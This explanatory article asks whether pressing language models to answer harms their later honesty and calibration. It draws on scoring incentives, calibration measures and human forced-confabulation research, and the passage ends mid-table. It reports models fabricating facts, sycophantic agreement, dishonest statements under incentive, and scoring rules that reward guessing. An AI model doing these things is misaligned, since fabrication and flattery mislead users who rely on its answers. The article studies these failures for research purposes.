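# Does pressuring AI models to answer damage their later honesty and calibration?

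## What it means to press a model for an answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing. When a user asks for a fact that the training text did not supply, the model can abstain, by declining or saying "I don't know", or answer anyway. Developers, prompts and users all influence which it does, and they often push it to answer.

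Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the birthday of a little-known computer scientist, and the chatbot says it does not know. The user replies that they are filling in a form that requires a date, so the chatbot gives 3 July. An hour later, when the form is finished and the user is no longer pressing for an answer, they ask how sure the chatbot is about the date and where it came from. The chatbot may admit that it made the date up, or it may say that it is 90% confident or that it had known the date all along. The question is whether pressure to answer makes a model less honest, or worse at judging what it knows, after the pressure has stopped.

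Psychology experiments on forced confabulation give some reason to ask whether pressuring a model to answer damages its later honesty and calibration. In these experiments, people must answer questions even when they don't know the answers, and sometimes they later remember what they made up as true.

Parts of the chatbot story are easy to find in practice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, reports that a commercial model with no access to a clock gave the current time in Tokyo to the minute, then apologized and withdrew the answer when the user asked whether it was sure. So models make up answers without much pressure, and at least sometimes withdraw them when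 mildly challenged. Neither exchange included a demand for an answer followed later by a neutral question.

### Where the pressure comes from

Pressure to answer is anything that discourages or prevents a model from abstaining. It can come from a reward during training, an instruction in the prompt, or a user who keeps insisting.

In pretraining, one of several stages of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. It learns regular things like spelling very well, but a birthday that appears only once, in an obituary, follows no pattern it could have learned elsewhere. When a pretrained model doesn't know a birthday, it tends to fill in a plausible date. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares learning such birthdays to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's birthday, where being able to tell cats from dogs doesn't help.

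Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. The examples typically pair questions with good replies, and training on them turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is a model trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. The scoring pressures the model to answer if a right answer earns a point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, because a guess can then raise the score but never lower it. DeVilling argues that human raters add to this pressure by marking down replies that admit doubt, though his paper is philosophical and does not measure what raters do.

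An instruction changes a model's input but not the model itself. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 4,326 short factual questions. With no instruction about guessing, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. With an instruction never to abstain, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and left 1.5% unanswered. Errors more than tripled while the instruction was in force, but the model was the same in both conditions.

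Users press by repeating a request, doubting a refusal, or hinting at the reply they would like. Hinting can lead to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing a user at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who promises not to report the model and asks it to say, just between the two of them, whether it really experiences things. A sycophantic reply would be that there is "something there", while a well-calibrated reply would reject the suggestion that the model is hiding the truth and include an admission that it does not know. This user wants a particular answer, whereas the user with the form would have accepted any date. Both kinds of pressure make abstention harder, but they could have different lasting effects, so experiments on one are only indirect evidence about the other.

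### How an effect could last

A model's output depends on its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its context, which is the text of the current conversation plus anything the surrounding software adds. An ordinary conversation changes the context but not the weights. If the user starts a new conversation and the software adds nothing from the old one, the model that answered "3 July" is in the same state as a model that was never asked the question.

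Carry-over, meaning an effect of pressure that lasts after the pressure ends, therefore needs a mechanism. The simplest is text still in the conversation. The software feeds the transcript back to the model at every turn, including the invented date, and the model may treat that date as evidence. Saved notes can have the same effect across conversations. Many chatbots and agents write summaries for later use, and a summary that reads "birthday: 3 July" omits the fact that the user demanded a guess. The remaining mechanism is a change in the model's weights. Training rewards change the weights directly, and a pressured conversation can also change them if the developer later trains on the transcript.

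The stakes differ a good deal between these routes, because a change to the weights affects every user of the model, while an effect within a transcript ends with that transcript.

They also exclude some evidence that can look like carry-over. If a model gives 3 July again after its context is cleared, and its weights haven't changed, the repeat isn't carry-over, because the date is likely for the same reasons as before. Only a comparison with a model that nobody pressed can show an effect. Similarly, if a developer starts every conversation with an instruction to answer everything, the model is still under pressure, so its answers don't show what happens after pressure ends.

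### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

*Self-Critique-Guided Curiosity Refinement* (2025) uses "honesty" broadly, to cover accurate information, well-calibrated confidence, openness about limits and resistance to leading prompts. A drop in honesty could then mean a drop in any of these. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use a narrower definition that is more useful here. A statement is honest if it matches the model's own belief, and the belief is accurate if it matches the truth. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages a lie. They then put the model in a situation that does encourage one, such as writing a press statement for someone with an interest in a falsehood, and compare what it says with that belief. None of the models whose results they show, all from early 2025 or before, was explicitly honest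 in more than 46% of cases.

In the birthday example, a model with no consistent belief about the date does not lie, on this definition, when it invents 3 July. It does lie if it later claims to have recalled the date while its unpressured answers show that it made the date up. If pressure changed the belief itself, so that the model now gives 3 July whenever anyone asks neutrally, the comparison would class the model as honest but inaccurate. This outcome most resembles the human false memory, and researchers would miss it without a record of what the model answered before the pressure.

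Self-knowledge is a model's ability to report what it knows, and whether it recalled an answer or made it up. It can depend heavily on the layout of a conversation. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026), six open models either copied a word from the user or supplied one of their own, and were then asked where the word came from. The models recognised their own words every time when asked immediately, but 48% of the time on average, which is about chance, when asked after a whole block of word pairs.

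Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

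ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

The sum runs over the groups, where n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, a is the share of the group's answers that are right, and c is the group's average confidence. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, there is one group and the ECE is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2. If it gives ten more answers at 60% confidence and six are right, the second group has no gap between accuracy and confidence, so the ECE falls to 0.1.

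A low ECE doesn't show that a model's answers are correct or that its wording conveys its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has an ECE of zero. A model may also assign 70% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, yet phrase every one as plain fact. DeVilling observes that the reader is then misled even though the numbers are calibrated.

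*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates a deeper limitation with two imaginary models. Model A always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Model B is right on 80% of questions and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, which gives an ECE of 0.16. Despite B's worse score, users can use its confidence to judge which answers to trust. They can't do this with A, because its confidence is the same for every answer. A lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its general level.

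### A lower threshold or poorer discrimination

We can picture a model's decision to answer as two steps. The model forms some confidence in its best answer, then answers if that confidence exceeds an answering threshold. Pressure might lower the threshold, or it might make the model's confidence worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. These effects are easy to confuse if we observe only the model's behavior.

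Suppose a model is given 100 questions and allowed to abstain. It answers 60 and gets 54 right. When forced to answer all 100, it gets 58 right, so the extra 40 answers add only four correct ones. Its errors rise from 6 to 42, although it has lost no knowledge. If the pressure has no lasting effect, the model returns to 60 answers and 6 errors once the pressure is removed. The table adds two ways in which the effect might last.

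| Condition | Answered | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to abstain, before pressure | 60 | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| Forced to answer | 100 | 58 | 42 | 0 |
| Free again, threshold lower | 80 | 56 | 24 | 20 |
| Free again, discrimination lost | 60 | 35 | 25 | 40 |

With a lower threshold, the model also answers half of the questions it used to decline, and gets two of those 20 right. If it loses its discrimination instead, it still declines 40 questions but picks them at random, and gets only 58% of the rest right. The model makes 24 errors in the first case and 25 in the second, so error counts alone barely distinguish the two. A stricter cut-off fixes the first problem but not the second, because a model without discrimination is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

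To tell them apart, one can have the model answer every question, record its confidence in each answer, and compute the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. In the example, if the answers the model would have volunteered are treated as high-confidence and the rest as low-confidence, the AUROC is 0.89 before the pressure. It stays the same when the threshold is lowered, but is 0.5 in the last row.

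GPT-5-mini's results follow the pattern in the first two rows. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. If those answers stayed the same when it was told to guess, it was right on only about 9% of the additional questions, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, offer fairly good evidence that some models decide whether to answer in two steps, first forming a level of confidence and then comparing it with a threshold. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with no option to abstain and then with one. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than question difficulty did, and the model was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 77%. In Gemma 3 27B, altering the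 internal activity associated with confidence moved the abstention rate between 66.5% and 7.0%. Most of that change came through confidence and a smaller part through the rule for using it. A general rise in confidence with a fixed threshold produces the same answers as a lower threshold would, but stated confidence can distinguish the two, because only the general rise worsens calibration.

A general rise in confidence is also the milder fault, because it can be corrected afterwards. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled all of GPT-4o's overconfident probabilities by a single number, which brought the ECE down to 0.046. The AUROC stayed at 0.90 because rescaling keeps the answers in the same order. GPT-4o made limited use of this good signal when deciding whether to abstain. With the option to abstain and a prompt that urged caution, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and abstained on 56.6%. Accuracy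 on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, when the signal should have allowed a much bigger gain. A model's choices about abstaining are therefore an imperfect guide to its confidence.

A small model that abstains often may just be responding to being offered the phrase "I abstain." Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 training snapshots of four open models. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

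Both discrimination and threshold vary across models and can shift. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measured the two separately in agents, which are models that carry out tasks. The best agent distinguished tasks it should decline from tasks it should perform about twice as well as the worst, on a scale where zero means no ability to distinguish them. For refusals of unsafe requests, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that changing a model's standing instructions mostly moves the threshold. Training can also change discrimination. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), fine-tuning aimed at self-knowledge raised the AUROC of several small models to about 0.75, in one case from 0.60. A reward for answering could in principle make discrimination worse.

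## Experiments in which people were made to invent answers

Experiments on forced confabulation, also called forced fabrication, show that people who make something up under pressure sometimes don't remember that they made it up. Kent State University's *Current Projects* summarises a series of these experiments from psychologist Maria Zaragoza's laboratory. Interviewers pressed children and college students to invent things about an event they had watched. The participants knew at the time that they were inventing, but they later had false memories of some of what they had made up.

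### How the experiments work

Forced confabulation grew out of older research on misleading information. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the usual procedure in that research, in which people watch a video of a burglar stealing money and then read an account in which he steals jewellery. Some of them later report that they saw him take jewellery. Forced confabulation differs in that participants have to make up the falsehood themselves, in response to a question that has no true answer.

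Participants first watch a film clip. An interviewer then questions each of them face to face, mixing questions about things that happened in the clip with questions about things that plainly did not. For example, the interviewer might ask what kind of hat the man at the door had on, even though nobody in the clip wore one. Participants are told beforehand that they must answer every question, even if they have to guess. They still tend to resist the false questions, so the interviewer keeps telling them to give their best guess until they produce an answer, such as "a straw hat".

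After a delay, often a week, the researchers test what participants remember of the clip. In a recognition test, they ask whether the straw hat was in the clip. In free recall, participants describe the clip in their own words, and the researchers look for inventions in the account. An invention is stronger evidence of a false memory when it appears in free recall, because nobody has just mentioned it to the participant. A recognition test needs a comparison with false items that the participant did not invent, since a person who says yes to nearly everything would otherwise seem to have many false memories.

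The resistance is useful to researchers. A participant who objects that there was no hat shows that they had no false memory of one at the time of the interview. If they remember a hat a week later, their memory changed in between. With an ordinary memory error, researchers can't tell whether the witness misremembered from the start.

### From single details to whole events

The early experiments dealt with isolated details. Ackil and Zaragoza published one of them in 1998, on age differences in susceptibility to these false memories. According to Kent State University, college students as well as young children confuse their own inventions with things they have seen. Later work that pooled the results of many such experiments also found this effect.

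Real witnesses often have to describe something much larger than a hat, such as how a robbery unfolded. In 2008 Chrobak and Zaragoza therefore forced participants to invent entire events, with people, places and actions that had never appeared in the clip. The participants objected strongly. They showed few false memories on a recognition test a week later.

After eight weeks, however, participants who described the clip freely included their inventions nearly 50% of the time. They did so even with events they had correctly rejected, in front of an experimenter, at the one-week test. If the researchers had stopped after a week, they would have concluded that people are fairly unlikely to make this kind of error when the invention is large and they have protested against it.

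The tests differed in form as well as timing, so the extra seven weeks may not explain the whole change. The difference in form probably makes the result more impressive, since it is usually easier to say yes to an event that someone else describes than to bring it up unprompted. A more serious complication is that some participants may have found the inventions familiar at eight weeks partly because an experimenter had asked about them again at one week.

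Researchers already knew that people could come to report whole events that never happened. In experiments on implanted memories, interviewers repeatedly suggest a false childhood event, such as getting lost in a shopping mall. Otgaar and colleagues give about 30% as the usual share of people who end up reporting it. This is a share of people, whereas the 50% in the 2008 experiment is how often inventions appeared, so comparing the two doesn't show which method is more powerful. But the 2008 participants had more reason to know that the event was false, because they had seen the clip only weeks earlier, made up the event themselves, and said that it was false.

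### What happens when the interviewer approves

In *Interviewing Witnesses*, Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues (2001) tested the effect of an interviewer's reaction to an invented answer. In two experiments, adults watched a video and then had to invent information about it in an interview. The interviewer confirmed some of the inventions, with replies such as "Yes, a straw hat is the correct answer", and responded to the rest with a neutral "O.K." and a repetition of the answer. The researchers could compare each participant's confirmed and unconfirmed inventions, so the comparison isn't affected by some people being more suggestible than others.

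A week later, participants had false memories of things they had knowingly invented. These false memories were more common, and participants were more confident in them, when the interviewer had confirmed the invention. One to two months after the interview, participants were also more likely to mention the confirmed inventions when describing the video freely.

Approval makes witnesses more confident about things that are false. Their confidence would therefore tend to become a worse guide to which memories are true, unless their confidence in true memories rose by as much.

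This experiment isolates the effect of approval, because the interviewer forced an answer in both conditions. It can't show whether being forced to invent an answer does more damage than guessing voluntarily. Testing that requires a second group who are free to say "I don't know", which other experiments have included.

Rich et al. also tested the effect of approval, in two experiments where participants had to invent events that would have caused something else. Confirming feedback such as "that's right!" again led to more false reports than neutral feedback did, this time in free recall after only a week. In the second experiment, the researchers warned participants about the misleading interview before asking them to describe what they had seen, but confirming feedback still increased false recall.

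The warning that the interview was misleading gave participants a good reason to leave their inventions out. This makes it less likely that those who repeated an invention remembered correctly and only wanted to be consistent or thought the experimenter expected it. False recall was somewhat lower in the experiment with the warning than in the one without it. That comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison of feedback within each experiment, because the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

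Approval might also change what people believe without changing what they remember. *Increasing false recognition rates with confirmatory feedback* (2003) addresses this distinction. The participant's mental representation of the straw hat might come to resemble their memory of the clip, or they might simply conclude that there must have been a hat because the interviewer said so. Otgaar and colleagues illustrate the difference by noting that people believe they were born but don't recollect it. They also note that people can vividly recollect an event they no longer believe took place. A witness who says "there was a hat, because the interviewer told me I was right" is wrong about the hat but correctly identifies where the idea came from. Researchers can't distinguish belief from recollection by asking only whether there was a hat.

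### Why an invention can come to feel like a memory

The best-known explanation is that false memories arise from errors in source monitoring, which means judging where a remembered item came from. According to this account, people judge the source by the qualities of the memory. They take it for something that happened to them if it resembles their usual true recollections, and are more likely to attribute it to imagination or reasoning if it contains traces of their own thinking.

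In the hat example, the participant may have to picture the man at the door before answering "straw". Soon afterwards, they can remember the picture as well as arguing with the interviewer and struggling to think of an answer. If they forget the argument and the effort sooner than the picture, after two months they will have an image of a man in a straw hat, much like a memory of seeing one. This would explain why people can reject an invention after one week and report it after eight.

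Otgaar and colleagues also describe two rival theories of false memory. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store the exact details of an experience separately from its general meaning. The details fade sooner, so people come to rely more on the general meaning, and an invention that fits it becomes harder to reject. Like source monitoring, this theory predicts that delay will make false memories more likely, so the eight-week result doesn't favour source monitoring over it. According to associative-activation theory, false memories come from links between memories. Thinking of one event activates related ones, including some that never happened, and a strong link makes a false memory more likely.

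In 2013, Chrobak and Zaragoza proposed the explanatory role hypothesis to account for which inventions last. According to *Mechanisms of eyewitness suggestibility*, they proposed that the chance of a false suggestion becoming a false memory depends on how much it helps to explain something. In their experiments, participants were especially likely to develop false memories of forced inventions that helped to explain outcomes they had really seen.

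In a hypothetical clip, a boy leaves a cabin dry and comes back soaked, and the clip doesn't show what happened outside. An interviewer makes one participant describe what happened, and the participant says that another boy pushed the boy into a lake. Whenever the participant later thinks about why the boy was wet, the push is the only explanation available. The straw hat doesn't explain anything, and the story makes just as much sense without it.

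The two accounts are compatible, because an invention that explains something may come to mind more often and may seem to belong with the scenes around it, which would make its source harder to judge. The hypothesis also complicates the comparison between small details and whole events. People find a whole event harder to invent and resist more when asked to, but a whole event is also much more likely to explain something than a detail such as the style of a hat.

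### Which parts have a counterpart in language models

Researchers can reproduce most of the interview with a language model. A question about the birthday of a person who never existed is unanswerable in the same way as the question about the hat. The birthday of a little-known real person is a less exact match, because a true date exists and the model may have partly learned it. Experimenters know everything in the clip they show to human participants, but nobody knows a model's training text that well. They therefore have to establish separately that the model lacks the answer, for instance by checking whether its answers agree with each other when it isn't pressured.

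An instruction never to abstain can be compared to the interviewer's rule that every question needs an answer, and a user who won't accept "I don't know" can be compared to the interviewer's repeated insistence. Training that rewards answers over abstentions is less like an interview, because it uses a great many examples, whereas the human experiments examine what happens to particular invented answers after one conversation.

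A model may not object as the human participants did. Some models will say that they don't know before giving in, which leaves a record like the participant's protest about the hat. Others will answer "3 July" immediately, so the experimenter needs other evidence that they were guessing, such as their confidence before the pressure began.

Researchers can easily imitate confirming feedback by having a user reply "yes, that's right" to a date the model invented. A grader that rewards invented answers during training would play a similar role. In a conversation, however, approval is also evidence that the answer is right. An interviewer who calls an answer correct presumably knows what was in the clip, and a user who confirms a date may have looked it up. A model that becomes more confident after such a reply could be reasoning sensibly from bad evidence. It would be a clearer failure if the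 model claimed it had known the date all along. Researchers therefore have to ask the model later where the answer came from, as well as whether it is true.

For the later test, the experimenter only has to ask the model a neutral question once it is no longer being pressed for an answer. The experimenter can also give the model the same warning as Rich et al., that the earlier questions had no true answers, and see whether it still stands by the date it gave.

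Unlike people, models do not forget gradually, because waiting changes neither a model's weights nor its context. A transcript also keeps the invented date and the user's demand word for word, giving the model a record of the interview that a human witness lacks. Adding text between the invention and the test most resembles a delay, and Ranjan and colleagues found that models lost track of their own words after a block of other material. A saved summary that keeps the date but omits the demand is closer to what source monitoring describes, because the content survives without the signs of where it came from. But this loss happens in one step, when the software writes the summary. The jump between one week and eight in the human experiments is therefore no reason to expect a model to get worse with time alone.

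Text conversations also have no counterpart to sensory detail. A human participant may end up with an image of a straw hat that resembles a real memory, but for a model, "3 July" is the same text whether it learned the date or made it up. This could make the model less likely to confuse the two, since it has no mental picture that grows more convincing over time, or more likely, since the words alone don't show where the date came from.

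The explanatory role hypothesis may transfer better to AI models, because it depends on how an invention fits with other information. Suppose a model invents a birthday of 3 July, and the conversation then uses that date to explain why the scientist's colleagues held a party in early July. The model might be slower to retract the date than if nothing else depended on it. The human results only suggest this, but an experimenter could test it by forcing the same invention in two conversations and using it to explain something in only one.

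## How large the human effect is and whether compulsion causes it

Experiments on forced confabulation usually find some false memories, but the number varies, and so does what the forced participants are compared with. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023) pooled these experiments in a preregistered meta-analysis, *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*. They found 19 suitable studies and obtained usable data from 12, which gave 25 effect sizes from 1,387 people. They could not get the data from Ackil and Zaragoza's original 1998 experiment.

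On average, people who had to invent answers later had more false memories than the comparison group or items. The size of the difference, measured as Hedges' g, was 0.61. To compute g, one takes the difference between two averages and divides it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

Here M₁ is the average number of false memories after forced invention, M₂ is the average in the control group, and SD is the pooled standard deviation. With a g of 0.61, a randomly chosen person from the forced group has a 67% chance of reporting more invented details than one chosen at random from the control group. If forcing had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

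The average effect is very probably above zero, since its 95% confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the average, runs from 0.21 to 1.00. The prediction interval, the range where we would expect the true effect in a new study of this type to fall, runs from −0.84 to 2.05. At the low end, forcing people to answer would substantially reduce false memories, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular experiment will find.

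The average also depends on the statistical model. Riesthuis and colleagues got 0.39 when they treated all 25 effect sizes as independent, and 0.61 when they accounted for some coming from the same study. They found no sign that researchers had left failed experiments unpublished, though one of their checks had a very wide margin of error.

### One average for two comparisons

The table shows how much the result depends on the comparison.

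| Comparison | Effect sizes | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 25 | 0.61 | 0.21 to 1.00 | −0.84 to 2.05 |
| Forced against control | 16 | 0.87 | 0.55 to 1.20 | −0.18 to 1.93 |
| Forced against voluntary | 9 | −0.36 | −0.60 to −0.12 | −0.91 to 0.19 |
| Within-subject designs | 7 | 1.12 | 0.55 to 1.70 | −0.28 to 2.53 |
| Between-subject designs | 18 | 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.70 | −0.89 to 1.53 |

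In the second row, the control is either people who answered honestly or false details that nobody had to invent. In the third row, the control is people who made up an answer although they were free to say "I don't know". The third row's figure is negative because voluntary inventions produced more false memories than forced ones. The overall 0.61 mixes these two comparisons, so it isn't a good estimate of either. Only three studies made the comparison with voluntary inventions, but they supplied 1,079 of the 1,387 participants.

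The last two rows divide the same 25 effect sizes by study design. Within-subject designs compare how each participant responds to details they had to invent and to false details that first appear in the final test. Between-subject designs compare different groups of people. The effect was large in the within-subject designs but not statistically significant in the between-subject designs.

That contrast is partly an artefact. Half of the 18 between-subject effect sizes compare forced with voluntary inventions, and these pull the average down. The other nine, which compare forced participants with a control group, must average more than 0.32. Some of the within-subject effect of 1.12 may come from hearing the question, because the interviewer had already asked about the invented details but had never mentioned the others.

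### Forced and voluntary answers

In 2007, Pezdek, Sperry and Owens compared forced with voluntary answers in two experiments. Their paper has the same main title, *Interviewing Witnesses*, as the 2001 paper on approval. Participants watched a video of a crime, then answered 16 questions that could be answered from the video and six that could not. Only one of the two groups could reply "don't know". A week later, everyone answered the same questions again, and both groups could reply "don't know".

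Participants were less likely to remember answers they had been forced to make up than answers they had made up voluntarily. When they gave the same answer to an unanswerable question both times, they were more confident in it the second time, whether or not they had been forced to answer the first time. Pressing people for answers also increased the number of false details they reported, but not the number of correct ones.

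People who are allowed to say "I don't know" tend to guess only when they already feel fairly sure, and their guesses may last because of that confidence rather than because they were voluntary. The results therefore don't show that forcing people to answer protects their memory. Riesthuis and colleagues point out that the analyses excluded many people in the voluntary groups because they hadn't invented anything, which removed the participants who most resembled the reluctant members of the forced group.

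A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a robber's shirt was plain, and 100 people are asked what logo was on it but may decline to answer. Twenty have a vague sense of an eagle and say so, and ten of them repeat it a week later. The other 80 decline both times. Another 100 people have to answer. Twenty have the same vague sense of an eagle, and ten of them repeat it. The other 80 pick a logo at random, and eight of them repeat it. People repeated 50% of the voluntary answers and 18% of the forced ones, but forcing people to answer raised the number who repeated an invented logo from 10 to 18.

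Compulsion could therefore do harm by making people invent more answers, even if each forced invention is less likely to last than a voluntary one. This would explain why pressing witnesses in the 2007 experiments increased their errors overall. The comparison can't show whether a given invention would have lasted longer if the same person had offered it freely, because researchers would have to know which of the forced participants would have answered anyway.

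### Whether the question does the work

Riesthuis and colleagues warn that an unanswerable question is itself misleading information. Asking what kind of hat a man wore, for example, implies that he wore one. Some of the false memories may therefore come from the question and not from being forced to answer it. Their evidence comes from Shapiro and Purdy (2005) and from Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2014), *The development of differential mnemonic effects of false denials and forced confabulations*. In both studies, control participants who were not forced to invent anything were still more likely to respond to an unanswerable question in the final test if they had heard it before.

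One possible reason is that people accept false information when they don't notice that it conflicts with what they saw. A question about a hat stands out the first time, when the memory of a bareheaded man is fresh. A week later, the question is familiar and stands out less than one about a new false detail.

This objection has limits because participants add details that the question didn't mention, such as that the hat was straw. If they later say only that there was a hat, the idea could have come from the question. If they say it was a straw hat, they are probably drawing on their own earlier answer, unless they would guess straw each time anyone asked.

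*Forced confabulation more strongly influences event memory if suggestions are other-generated* (Pezdek, Lam and Sperry, 2009) examined what happens when the question does supply the answer. Participants again watched a crime video, answered questions, and answered the same questions a week later. They were more likely to repeat a forced answer if the question had suggested it than if they had made it up. This supports the view that outside information causes much of the damage. It also fits source monitoring, since people may reject an answer they invented because they remember the effort of inventing it. But both kinds of answer were forced, so the result can't show what effect the suggestion would have had without forcing.

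Other evidence indicates that producing an answer matters too. Lane and Zaragoza (2007) suggested false items to participants and had some of them describe the items, while others read the same descriptions. Those who produced the descriptions had more false memories and more often claimed to remember the items vividly. They were also better at remembering where the items had come from. So a participant can correctly remember describing a hat for the interviewer and still believe they saw one in the clip. Researchers would miss the false memory if they asked only whether the hat had come up in the interview.

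The 2014 experiment comes closer to isolating compulsion, because a group forced to answer and a group free not to respond heard the same questions. The participants were children aged 6 to 8, children aged 10 to 12, and adults. A week later, Otgaar, Howe and colleagues found a forced confabulation effect only in the youngest group. This is one experiment, though, and the difference between children and adults was not significant across the meta-analysis. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that compulsion adds much for adults after a week when the details are small.

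For whole events, a longer delay seems to matter. According to Riesthuis and colleagues, Chrobak and Zaragoza's 2013 experiments found the effect after six weeks with both free recall and recognition, which makes it less likely that the change of test explains the eight-week result from 2008. However, the interviewer in these experiments supplied the central falsehood, and it was much larger than a hat. In the clip, a camp counsellor loses her balance and falls. The interviewer told participants that a prank had caused the fall, then made them invent details of who had played it and how.

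### Later work on lying and memory

Riesthuis and colleagues called for a direct, preregistered replication of the 1998 experiment, but Riesthuis's *Publications*, a list that runs to 2025, does not include one. A related finding, from the shopping-mall study, has had more scrutiny. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* describes a full preregistered replication by Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, who asked participants whether they thought the memory was real, whereas the original study relied on outside judges. The interviewer supplies the false event in this procedure, so it doesn't test forced invention.

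More recent experiments on lying show why the choice of control group matters. In *Investigating how adopting different deceptive strategies simultaneously affects memory* (Battista, Otgaar and colleagues, 2025), participants watched a mock crime and then either told the truth about it or lied by denying things, claiming not to remember and making things up. A third group answered no questions. A week later, when everyone was asked to be honest, the liars remembered fewer correct details than the truth-tellers and reported more false ones. The third group did worse than both.

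In the study by Battista and colleagues, liars had worse memory than truth-tellers but better memory than a group that answered no questions. Without that third group, lying would have seemed to damage memory. A likely explanation is that talking about an event is practice at remembering it, and liars get less of this practice than truth-tellers. The same difference in practice could make forced confabulation seem to damage memory in experiments where the comparison group spends the interview giving honest answers.

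Lack of practice can't explain everything, though. In *Lying on misleading information* (2024), participants read about a case, and some of them lied in line with false information about it. Those who lied later made more memory errors than people who had answered no questions, but the people who had answered no questions remembered fewer correct details, as in the 2025 experiment. Lying therefore seems to have preserved some true memories while adding false ones.

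People who lie do not generally come to believe the lie. In their 2023 review, Otgaar and colleagues describe experiments in which participants falsely claimed to have had a childhood experience that they had earlier rated as unlikely. A week later, most rated it as even less likely, and only 10–16% moved towards believing it. Lying on instruction about one's own life is different from guessing about a film, but the result is evidence against a general rule that people come to believe what they make up.

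### What a test on models would have to compare

A researcher who presses a model for someone's birthday, and later finds it confident that the answer is 3 July, faces the same difficulties. The confidence might come from the pressure, from having answered at all, or from something in the question. To separate these causes, the researcher needs one group of conversations in which the model is free to answer or abstain, and another in which it sees the question but doesn't answer, perhaps because the user withdraws it and changes the subject.

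The second group matters most when the question contains a falsehood. Suppose a user asks what year a computer scientist won a prize she never won. The model might later treat the prize as real because the question mentioned it, even if nobody had made the model name a year. A question about her birthday carries less of this risk because it assumes only that she has one.

The selection problem is easier to solve with models than with people. A witness has only one first interview, but researchers can restart a model from the same state as often as they like. They can ask each question several times with abstention allowed, to learn which ones the model usually answers, and then press it to answer all of them in new conversations. This lets them compare forced and free answers to the same questions, and look separately at the answers the model gives only under pressure. They should count every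 question, including those on which the model abstained when allowed to, or they will repeat the mistake in the logo example.

The human experiments mostly measure memory for the invented items themselves, so they offer little guidance on whether pressure harms honesty or calibration more widely. One exception is *The impact of fabrication on recognition memory* (2022), in which participants read lists of related words aloud, and some then had to claim that they had read two extra words. Those participants later falsely remembered the words they had made up, but they were no more likely than the others to falsely remember the unread word that linked the whole list, a common error in such experiments. To find out whether any harm to a model is similarly limited, researchers would have to test it on unrelated questions as well as on the ones it was pressed to answer.

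## Why scoring rules reward guessing, and what that predicts

The experiments on people examine what happens to an answer after someone has had to make it up. In a September 2025 paper from OpenAI, published in revised form in *Nature* in April 2026, Adam Kalai and colleagues ask why a language model would make up an answer. They argue that most tests of language models reward guessing, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

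### The expected score of a guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right about a date scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose the designers of a test want a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. They can give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score from answering is:

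p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is zero when p equals t and positive only when p is higher. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). The model that is 20% sure now scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average by answering, so it should abstain.

| Chance of being right | Average score from answering, no penalty | Average score from answering, t = 0.75 | Score from abstaining |
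|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

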